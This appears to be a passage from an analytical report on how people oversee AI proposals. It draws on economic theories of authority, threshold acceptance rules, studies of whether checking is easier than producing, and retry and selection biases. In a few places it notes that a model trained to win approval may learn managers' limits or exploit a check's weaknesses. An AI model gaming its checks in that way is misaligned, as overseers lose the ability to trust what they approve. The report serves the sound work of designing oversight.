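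Aghion and Tirole note an exception. If some proposals would do real harm, an uninformed acceptor can refuse any proposal that comes without evidence ruling this out. The acceptor must be able to verify that evidence, so a test result could qualify but a bare assurance would not. Where no such evidence exists, the decision depends on how common harmful proposals are. If a sound change to a computer system saves £1,000 and a harmful one costs £20,000, blind approval saves money on average only when fewer than one change in 21 is harmful.

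The theory also predicts that people will check less as a proposer improves. In the example above, the average result rises from about 70 to about 82 when the acceptor is informed in 50 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent. If the proposer's favourites were worth 95 instead of 70, the same extra work would raise the average only from about 88 to about 93. A sensible manager would then spend the time on something else, and the proposer would gain real authority because its proposals are good. But the manager knows the figure of 95 only from earlier checks. If the model gets worse after an update, a manager who has stopped checking won't find out from the approvals.

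Several other conditions shift real authority to the proposer:

- **Overload.** A superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's projects.
- **Urgency.** When a product will soon be obsolete, the superior makes a cursory investigation and approves. Aghion and Tirole give the example of thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved and then have no time to do anything but accept it.
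- **Shared responsibility.** When several superiors share the gains from a project, each has less reason to investigate it. Unless investigating gets steeply more expensive for each person who does more of it, the group ends up knowing less than a single superior would.

All of these apply to an engineer who receives 40 AI-written code changes on a Friday afternoon, with two colleagues also listed as approvers.

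When estimating how often an acceptor is informed, it helps to define "informed" strictly. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an informed acceptor knows what every option is worth, including those the proposer left out. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a recruiting agent that processes 2,000 applications and shortlists 30. A manager who carefully studies all 30 still knows nothing about the other 1,970, so by this standard the manager is uninformed.

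People can also check the wrong thing. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) recalls a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant where users checked that the sources for an answer existed. They didn't check whether anybody had updated those sources in 2026, and nobody had. Heil concludes that the AI had already framed the answer and people were verifying it within that frame. He finds nearly the same concern in a recent essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss, which opens with the widespread belief that keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, keeping a human in the loop preserves formal authority, but whether it also preserves real authority depends on what that human knows.

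A high approval rate is as hard to interpret here as it is for a company board. Heil cites an Anthropic study in which experts took the AI's pick 86 per cent of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone who was in control. Aghion and Tirole similarly point out that a superior with firm control may rarely overrule subordinates, because subordinates don't propose ideas they expect to be refused.

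Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded. Human subordinates put less work into finding good projects when they expect their superior to overrule them, and overload convinces them that their projects are likely to go ahead. This conclusion should not carry over to AI, because a model doesn't put in less work after somebody rejects its plan. With a model as proposer, the main drawback of more checking is the time it takes the checker, so an organisation has less reason to tolerate overload than it would with human staff. The exception is a model that its developer retrains on the record of approvals, since refusals would then affect what it proposes.

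### Fixing the criteria in advance

An acceptor who can't search for options can still decide what would be good enough. For example, when two companies want to merge, they study many ways to structure the deal, but the regulator sees only the one they propose. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) asked how much an acceptor loses by leaving the search to a proposer with different interests.

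In the main version of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the proposer draws a fixed number of options at random. Each option has one value for the acceptor and another for the proposer. The acceptor announces a threshold beforehand and accepts a proposal only if its value to the acceptor reaches that threshold. The proposer then submits the qualifying option it likes best. If none qualifies, both sides get zero. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare the value the acceptor gets with what it would have got by picking its favorite from the same options.

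They prove that the right threshold always secures at least half of that amount on average, however much the two sides' interests conflict. This threshold is the median value of the best option, the level that the best option has an even chance of beating. (If several options can have exactly that value, the acceptor may need to demand strictly more than the threshold.) The proof uses the mathematics of prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or pass up each one before seeing the next.

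Half the time at least one option qualifies, and the acceptor then gets at least the threshold, so it gets at least half the threshold on average. The acceptor also gets a share of the value above the threshold, because when exactly one option qualifies, the proposer has to submit it, even if it likes that option least. For any given option, the chance that no other option qualifies is at least one half, so the acceptor captures at least half of this extra value on average. Together, these two amounts are at least half of what the acceptor could have found alone.

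To see how the rule works, suppose a model looks at ten options whose values to the acceptor are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best of the ten is worth about 91 on average. Suppose also that the proposer is as hostile as possible and always submits the worst option the acceptor will accept.

| Acceptor's rule | Chance that some option qualifies | Average result for the acceptor |
|---|---|---|
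| Accept anything | 100% | 9 |
| Accept only 80 or more | 89% | 78 |
| Accept only 93.3 or more (the median of the best) | 50% | 48 |

The median threshold achieves the guaranteed half, and a lower one does much better. The guarantee has to hold for every spread of values, including those where most options are worthless and a few are excellent, so an acceptor who knows the actual spread can usually choose a better threshold than the one in the proof. Even a rough threshold is far better than none, at least against a hostile proposer.

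Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees for cases where the two sides' values are unrelated. A simple threshold then secures about 63 per cent of what the acceptor could have found. If the acceptor can also see how much the proposer gains from its proposal, it can set a higher threshold for proposals that benefit the proposer more, and the share approaches 74.5 per cent as the number of options grows. A firm that knows its hiring model overrates applicants from large companies could likewise demand stronger evidence for those applicants.

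All of this depends on the acceptor correctly judging what a proposal is worth to it. The proposer chooses among the options that pass, so it can propose a poor option that the acceptor mistakenly scores at 85. An acceptor who can't judge quality until two years later, as with a new employee, has no such guarantee.

The acceptor also needs to know how many options the proposer examined. A threshold of 93.3 suits a search through ten options, but if the model looked at only two, there is a 13 per cent chance that either will qualify. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the proposer searched may matter more than knowing how much it benefits. The extent of the search is easier to establish for a model than for a company, because software can log every option the model considered.

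The rule also works only if the acceptor keeps to it. When the best available proposal is worth 75 and the alternative is zero, a manager who announced a threshold of 80 will be tempted to make an exception. If the proposer can expect exceptions, it has less reason to look for a better proposal. A program that returns proposals below the threshold removes that temptation, but only if the manager can't easily change the setting.

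Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that, in theory, an acceptor gains nothing by asking the same proposer for several options. It can do as well as it would in any more elaborate exchange by accepting or refusing a single proposal under suitable criteria. This result assumes that the acceptor can work out those criteria beforehand. People often discover what they want only by comparing options, so they may still have good reason to ask for several.

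### When the proposer has no goals

All of this work is about proposers that want something, such as a bigger budget or a favourite project. It is unclear whether a model wants anything in that sense. The essay *When Execution Is No Longer Human* treats current AI agents as systems that people design, deploy and govern, without ends of their own. If that is right, it may seem wrong to analyse a model as if it were a department head seeking a bigger budget.

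Consistent leanings are enough to produce much the same results, though. In the earlier example, the manager wants to replace 40 servers and has 10 on order. A model that habitually overestimates the need proposes 90. The manager refuses, the software asks for a smaller plan, and the model proposes 80. The manager refuses again, and the model proposes 70. If the manager judges each plan only against the 10 servers on order, they accept, which is the same outcome a calculating agenda setter would get. It requires no strategy, only a model that leans upward and a loop that stops at the first approval. A manager who refused a few more times would do better, but that takes patience and some idea of what the next proposal will be.

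Training a model to win approval, which Drexler warned against, can have a similar effect, because the model may learn where the managers' limits are. Random errors, such as proposing 90 one year and 5 the next, cause trouble but don't steer the company's decisions in any particular direction.

Aghion and Tirole's calculation also applies to a proposer without a goal. The 72 per cent depends on who is informed, and the average value of the proposer's favourites can be low because of either self-interest or bias in its training data. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee holds only if the proposer submits a qualifying option whenever it has found one. A self-interested proposer does this because it gets nothing otherwise, but a model may submit an option that fails the criteria even though it found one that passes. Ordinary software can prevent this by applying the threshold to every option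 the model generates. If the software can reliably measure each option's value, it may as well pick the best one, which removes the loss from delegation. AlphaEvolve's evaluator does roughly this with computer programs.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) identifies familiar problems with AI agents, including unequal information, discretion and loyalty. But he argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. That is a reason to prefer remedies that work regardless of how the proposer reaches its decisions.

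### Comparing the remedies

A better fallback is often the cheapest protection, because it works even if nobody understands how the model reached its proposal. In the server example, raising the reversion outcome from 10 to 30 reduced the result from 70 to 50. An organisation can improve its fallback by keeping last year's plan ready to use, maintaining a simple rule that gives an adequate answer, or retaining staff who can do the job by hand. A better fallback also makes blind approval less attractive, because refusing does less harm. However, it doesn't help the acceptor find better options, and someone has to pay to maintain it.

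A competing proposal works in a similar way. If a second model suggests replacing 20 servers, the manager can refuse anything above 60, because 20 is now the alternative and 60 is equally far from the 40 the manager wants. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would bring the result all the way to the middle voter's preference. AI models also don't necessarily compete. Two models with similar training may both propose 70, which gives the manager a second opinion but no new alternative. A simple formula or a colleague's ten-minute estimate may be more useful than another large model, even if it is less accurate, because its errors are likely to be different.

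Informing the acceptor is the most direct way to restore their real authority. If the manager is informed half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the share of cases an informed proposer controls falls from 72 to 45 per cent. This remedy is also the most exposed to Kolt's objection, because people can't investigate thousands of fast and opaque decisions. Their time is best spent on cases where the model's leanings matter most, and on options it left out.

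Criteria that the acceptor sets beforehand can handle any number of proposals if software can apply them. They also protect against a thoroughly hostile proposer, whereas a better fallback gives only limited protection. But they are only as good as the acceptor's ability to recognise a good proposal. Rival proposals have the same weakness, because somebody has to choose between them.

Because the firm is poor at judging hiring proposals, it should start with the fallback and with information, by lining up a capable temp and looking at some of the rejected applications. The server manager can probably judge a plan well once it arrives, so it makes sense to set the criteria first, for example by requiring a recorded fault or an expired warranty for every machine on the list.

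## Finding out whether proposals are easier to check than to produce

A threshold like Kleinberg and Kleinberg's protects acceptors only if they can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Designers often assume they can, because checking work seems to take less skill than doing it. Researchers have tested this on mathematics, factual questions and other tasks, and found that checking is often easier, but the advantage depends on the task, the difficulty of the particular case and the proposer's ability.

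### Defining the gap

Comparing several abilities of the same model is one way to make the idea precise. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, distinguish generating an answer, discriminating (judging whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (describing the flaw). A model that discriminates better than it generates can recognize some of its own bad answers. If it also discriminates better than it critiques, it can't always show people why they are bad.

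A human acceptor needs the critique because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. When Saunders and colleagues gave people a model's critiques of written summaries, they found about 50 per cent more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to point out flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to tell whether an answer was flawed.

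Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the improvement that comes from filtering a model's answers by its own judgement:

gap = average quality of the answers that pass the filter − average quality of all the answers

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model score each answer, and dropped the ones with low scores. The gap is the gain in accuracy from this filtering. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and its filter keeps 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 66 that remain, 82 per cent are right, so the gap is 22 percentage points. A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one point, so they also report a relative gap, which is the gain as a share of the room for improvement. For the first model, it is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

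Filtering can help even if the judge is right less often than the producer. Suppose the producer gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right only 78 times out of 100, yet about 95 per cent of the answers it accepts are right, though it also rejects 18 right answers. Filtering improves accuracy whenever the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. So "checking is easier than producing" can mean that the judge is right more often than the producer, or only that filtering improves the results.

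The definition also works when one model produces and another judges, which is closer to the arrangements in this report. Song and colleagues found that the gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable producers. When models filtered their own answers to mathematics questions, the smallest ones gained nothing under nearly every scoring method, although they answered some questions correctly. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been trained to follow instructions.

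### The analogy with NP problems

In computer science, 3-SAT is a famous example of a problem whose solutions are quick to check but apparently slow to find. One instance might have 300 switches and a list of 1,000 rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. There are 2^300 possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a clerk can check any proposed setting by looking up at most 3,000 switch positions.

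3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP.

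In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than that P and NP differ. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of switches. The minimum work would then double each time a certain fixed number of switches was added. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation found by an AI model. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). This grows more slowly than *n*, so finding a solution need not take exponential time in the hypothesis's sense.

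The new running time is still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large. The algorithm also doesn't help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), more than any computer could store.

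The refutation does weaken one informal argument for a large gap. The same blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons for believing that P and NP differ. One is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, though the post concedes that this is not mathematical evidence. People had also failed for decades to find the kind of algorithm that the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out, and then two AI models found one within weeks. The other main reason is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy, and the refutation does not affect that argument.

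The refutation was itself a proposal that somebody had to check. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed their results with a proof checker, but people had a harder time. Xu Yue's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), in China Science Daily, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and that he and his colleagues prepared a clearer one before the release. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation had appeared.

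The analogy also has a limit that matters for ranked lists. A clerk can quickly confirm that a particular setting of the switches works, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm in general that no setting works. The hiring manager has the same trouble confirming that an applicant is the best of the 200. Another limit is that complexity theory describes how the time for a perfect check grows with the size of the problem, but an acceptor with ten minutes needs to know how often they will be right, which can only be found by measuring it.

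### Checking competition proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested how well models check difficult mathematics. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. After removing unsuitable solutions, they had 200 left, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians labelled 1,080 of these steps correct and 780 incorrect, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect.

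Twenty-nine models then judged the same steps. The results for six of them show a clear pattern:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1 judged 63 per cent of all steps correctly but missed 86 per cent of the errors, so an overall accuracy figure would partly hide the problem. Pandit and colleagues examined one open model's mistakes and found that it accepted claims without enough support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input, and the verifier accepted it.

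When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on a measure combining both columns of the table rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgements made almost no difference for a smaller model in the same series.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking was easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each judged their own solutions, and on nearly every problem the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as grounds for some optimism, but it is weak evidence because the two shares aren't comparable. If only 20 per cent of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that rejects every step without reading it is right 80 per cent of the time. The more informative catch rates in the table suggest that the best models of 2025 could check this kind of work fairly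 well, while most others could not. Gemini also caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, which is a reason not to let a model approve its own proposals.

### How difficulty and skill change the result

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined what makes checking succeed. They used about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and 15 models that each served as both generator and verifier. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and they measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across the models. The verifiers then judged eight answers per problem from each model, half right and half wrong where possible.

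On easier problems, verifiers accepted more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught followed no clear pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. A verifier whose own solution is wrong will then reject a correct answer because the two disagree. In a sample of hard problems, 39 per cent of the wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. An acceptor who relies on their own quick solution could make the same mistake, particularly when a proposal is unusual but sound.

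The generator's skill mainly affected the catch rate. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the errors made by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to catch, whereas a strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

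Even with a better proposer, the acceptor can therefore approve nearly as many bad proposals as before. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals are bad and the acceptor catches 68 per cent of them, so about ten get through. The firm then upgrades the model, which cuts the number of bad proposals by two thirds, to 10 of every 100. But the acceptor now catches only 17 per cent of them, so about eight still get through.

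A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, verifiers did worse than guessing. These models are all well behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the relationships held across all three kinds of problem for almost every verifier.

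### Recognising and recalling facts

Facts differ because checking one may require memory instead of reasoning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the gap between checking and producing facts from the computational gap in problems like 3-SAT and from an aesthetic gap, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. They invented 150 facts, including the cures for imaginary diseases, so that no model could have seen them. They then trained eight small and medium-sized models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They tested recall by asking for the cure, and recognition by asking whether a named substance was the cure, using both correct and incorrect substances.

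The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, but with further training, recall usually caught up. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined slowly.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not recall somewhat better-known ones, and they could do both for the best-known. A model acceptor that works from memory is therefore most useful for moderately obscure facts, because its approval is weak evidence on the most obscure ones and a similar proposer would rarely get the well-known ones wrong.

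### Learning to check without learning to produce

The strongest verifiers in *Hard2Verify* were roughly the models best at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution may require some ability to solve the problem. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking does not require this ability in general.

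Their theorem concerns a judge built from a language model's own probabilities. The judge scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

score = β × ln(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

Here β is a fixed positive number. A reliable judge must score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by some margin δ. Razin and colleagues show that this is possible even if the total probability of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. Judging depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large that probability is. So a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while still having less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct one.

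Researchers compared checking proposals with producing them using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is simple, but finding one is an NP-complete problem. They trained a small language model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, it picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time. It never succeeded when asked to write a valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

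So a firm can't rule out a model as an acceptor just because it is bad at producing proposals. But the theorem shows only that such a judge can exist, and the experiment used a task with a short, mechanical check. Checking a competition proof requires much of the reasoning that writing one does, which may be why the two abilities went together in *Hard2Verify*.

### Where checking is as hard as producing, or harder

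People who can write a good contract can usually spot a bad one. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) propose that generative models may differ, producing impressive work without understanding it equally well. Their experiments with text and images supported the hypothesis, although the results varied by task. A model might, for example, draft a lease that looks like a lawyer's and then misread one of its clauses. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and Zhou and colleagues found that models that produce better work are generally better judges. The practical lesson is to choose a model acceptor by testing its judgement rather than by the quality of its drafts.

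The gap also closes when a model becomes as good at producing answers as it is at checking them. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, and the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had small models learn from one another's answers to mathematics questions. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average, and the average gap shrank by 26 to 40 per cent. If a developer has already trained a model this way, having it check its own work may add little.

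Some claims can't be checked without fresh evidence. A model can write "the supplier's licence is still valid" in a second, but somebody has to contact the licensing office to check it. Careful reading doesn't help, because the sentence looks equally plausible whether it is true or false. A second model with no access to the register may even confirm outdated information. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked for it. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they agreed to the new one and still agreed to the old one. The training data didn't include the fact that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates often leave that out too.

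Long plans are also hard to check because one bad step can ruin the whole plan. If an acceptor judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of judging every step of a 50-step plan correctly. Checking can also take longer than producing. In *Hard2Verify*, the mathematicians needed 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and another 63 to review the grading, whereas Gemini took at most 15 minutes to write one. The grading alone took about as long as contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get to solve a problem. A business plan is even harder to check, since some of its steps depend on how customers and competitors will react.

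Value judgements may have no answer key. If a model proposes spending a city's surplus on a library instead of a park, the council can check the cost and the opening date, but no expert can supply the correct choice. Production accuracy and judging accuracy then have no clear meaning. The council can still measure whether its members agree with one another, and whether they reach the same verdict when they see the proposal again a month later. If they don't, their approval is weak evidence of the proposal's merits.

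### Measuring the gap on a particular task

Published results can suggest what to expect, but a firm's own task, proposer and acceptors will differ from the ones in these experiments. It can measure the gap directly in six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a correct proposal before anybody looks at one.
2. Collect proposals that the model makes on real cases, mistakes included. Invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it takes less knowledge to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".
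3. Obtain trusted labels from people who have more time or information than the acceptor will have, and have someone else review them.
4. Sort the cases by difficulty, for example by how often several different models get them right. The acceptor's verdicts should play no part in this.
5. Have the acceptors judge the proposals without seeing the labels, using the same screen and the same amount of time as in their normal work.
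6. Have the acceptors produce their own answers to similar cases, without seeing the model's.

Labeling which proposals are right takes the most work. At the rates in *Hard2Verify*, labeling 200 solutions takes over 500 hours. A refund decision takes far less time to label, but a firm that lacks the resources to find out which proposals were right also can't know how well its acceptors are doing.

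The table below gives invented results for a customer service department where a model drafts refund decisions and employees accept or refuse them.

| | 300 easy cases | 100 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's drafts that are correct | 285 (95%) | 60 (60%) |
| Correct drafts that employees accept | 279 of 285 (98%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong drafts that employees refuse (catch rate) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
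| Verdicts that are right | 291 (97%) | 64 (64%) |
| Accepted drafts that are correct | 279 of 282 (99%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |
| Employees' own answers that are correct | 96% | 75% |

Across all 400 cases, the employees' verdicts are right 89 per cent of the time, but accepting every draft would give the right verdict 86 per cent of the time, because the model is right that often. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. After this correction, the employees have an advantage of two points on the easy cases and four on the hard ones.

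The last row shows that the employees are slightly better at checking than at producing on easy cases, but worse at checking on hard ones. On hard cases they get 75 per cent right when they work from scratch and only 64 per cent when they judge the model's draft. They also wrongly accept 24 hard drafts, compared with three easy ones. The department should consider having employees decide the hard cases themselves before they see a draft, or giving them information that the draft leaves out.

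Filtering still improves the results in both groups, by about four points on the easy cases and seven on the hard ones. The check misses most of the errors in the hard cases, but a department that looked only at these gains would conclude that it works best there.

The number of wrong proposals limits how precisely a test can measure the catch rate. With 40 wrong drafts and a catch rate of 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. It is wider for the easy group, which has only 15 wrong drafts. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, the department needs about 800 drafts to find 40 wrong ones. It can reduce the acceptors' work by showing them all the wrong drafts and only a sample of the correct ones, as long as it restores the real proportions when it calculates overall accuracy. It should not tell the acceptors the proportion of wrong drafts, because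 they may check more carefully if they know that half are wrong.

A measurement applies only to the proposer it tested. The fall from 68 to 17 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' experiment came from changing the generator while the verifier stayed the same, so a department that upgrades its model needs to repeat the test with new drafts.

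## Setting the acceptance rule when the check makes mistakes

Testing an acceptor on labelled proposals, as the refund department did, measures the share of good proposals that pass and the share of bad ones that pass. To know how far to trust an accepted proposal, an organisation also needs the share of all submitted proposals that are good.

### How likely an accepted proposal is to be good

Suppose a model makes 100 proposals, of which 30 are good. A check passes 90 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones, so it passes 27 of the 30 good ones and 7 of the 70 bad ones. Of the 34 accepted proposals, 27 are good, or 79 per cent. In general, if *g* is the share of proposals that are good, *a* the share of good ones that pass and *b* the share of bad ones that pass:

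share of accepted proposals that are good = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

On a harder task, perhaps only 5 of the 100 proposals are good. The same check then passes 4.5 good proposals and 9.5 bad ones on average, so only 32 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. The check is 90 per cent accurate, but 90 per cent of the proposals it accepts are good only when half of the proposals it receives are good.

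The calculation is simpler with odds. The original proposals are 30 good to 70 bad. A pass multiplies those odds by *a*/*b*, which is 9 here, giving 270 to 70. This ratio measures how much the acceptor learns from a pass. The refund employees passed 80 per cent of the correct hard drafts and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.33, so the share of correct drafts rose only from 60 per cent of all hard drafts to 67 per cent of those they passed.

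Passing bad proposals does more to weaken trust in what the check accepts than refusing good ones does. Wrongful refusals mainly make the organisation lose good proposals. If the check above passed 5 per cent of bad proposals instead of 10, the share of accepted proposals that are good would rise from 79 to 89 per cent. If it still passed 10 per cent of bad proposals but refused 5 per cent of good ones instead of 10, the share would rise only to 80 per cent.

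### Adding a second check

An organisation can require each proposal to pass two checks. If the second is as good as the first and its errors are independent, 24.3 of the 30 good proposals and 0.7 of the 70 bad ones pass both on average, so 97 per cent of the accepted proposals are good. However, two checks wrongly refuse nearly twice as many good proposals as one. A second check that always gives the same verdict as the first adds nothing, and most real pairs of checks fall between these two cases.

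| Second check | Good proposals accepted (of 30) | Bad proposals accepted (of 70) | Accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that always repeats the first | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Repeats the first half the time, otherwise independent | 25.7 | 3.9 | 87% |
| Fully independent | 24.3 | 0.7 | 97% |

In all these cases the second check catches 90 per cent of bad proposals when used alone, so its catch rate doesn't reveal the overlap. An organisation can measure the overlap by running the second check on the bad proposals that the first one passed. An independent check would catch 90 per cent of them, but the one in the middle row would catch only 45 per cent.

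### Retrying until something passes

After a refusal, software can ask the model for another proposal. With a perfect check, this would eventually produce a good proposal on any task where the model is capable of one. With an imperfect check, retrying also gives bad proposals more chances to pass. In the first example, each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of producing a good proposal that passes and a 7 per cent chance of producing a bad one that passes. The first proposal to pass is therefore good 79 per cent of the time, regardless of how many attempts preceded it. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of accepting a good proposal from 27 to 78 per cent, and the chance of accepting a bad one from 7 to 20 per cent. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of accepting a good proposal can't exceed 79 per cent.

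Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan were the first to demonstrate this ceiling clearly, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the check. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to see which ones worked. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

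They also found that accepted programs got worse as the number of attempts grew, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's proposals are good 58 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 2 per cent of the time on hard ones, and the two kinds of task are equally common. The average is still 30 per cent. The model gets a proposal accepted on most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones.

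| Attempt on which a proposal passes | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| 1st | 79% |
| 2nd | 70% |
| 3rd | 57% |
| 4th | 44% |
| 5th | 33% |
| 10th | 16% |

If the software retries until every task has an accepted proposal, only 54 per cent of the accepted proposals are good.

When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Results varied between models, and when the penalty was low, some benefited from many more attempts. The experiments covered only short coding tasks and models from 2024, and assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. Current models would do far better on these tasks, but a better model only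 raises the limit on accuracy and doesn't remove it. Training a proposer on the check's approval can increase false acceptance further, because the model may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

Later work has mostly tried to raise the limit by improving the check. It has also shown that picking one proposal from many is harder than judging each on its own.

### Choosing the highest score

Many systems score all the proposals and take the one with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen proposal will on average turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are right on average. This happens because a proposal is more likely to rank first if its score is too high.

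In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 with ten and 2.7 with 200.

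The same thing happens when the options differ. Suppose the 200 job applicants have an average ability of 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will average about 89, but the applicant who gets it will have a true ability of about 69 on average, so half of that applicant's apparent lead over the average is error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some figures affected by a simulation error, but confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart.

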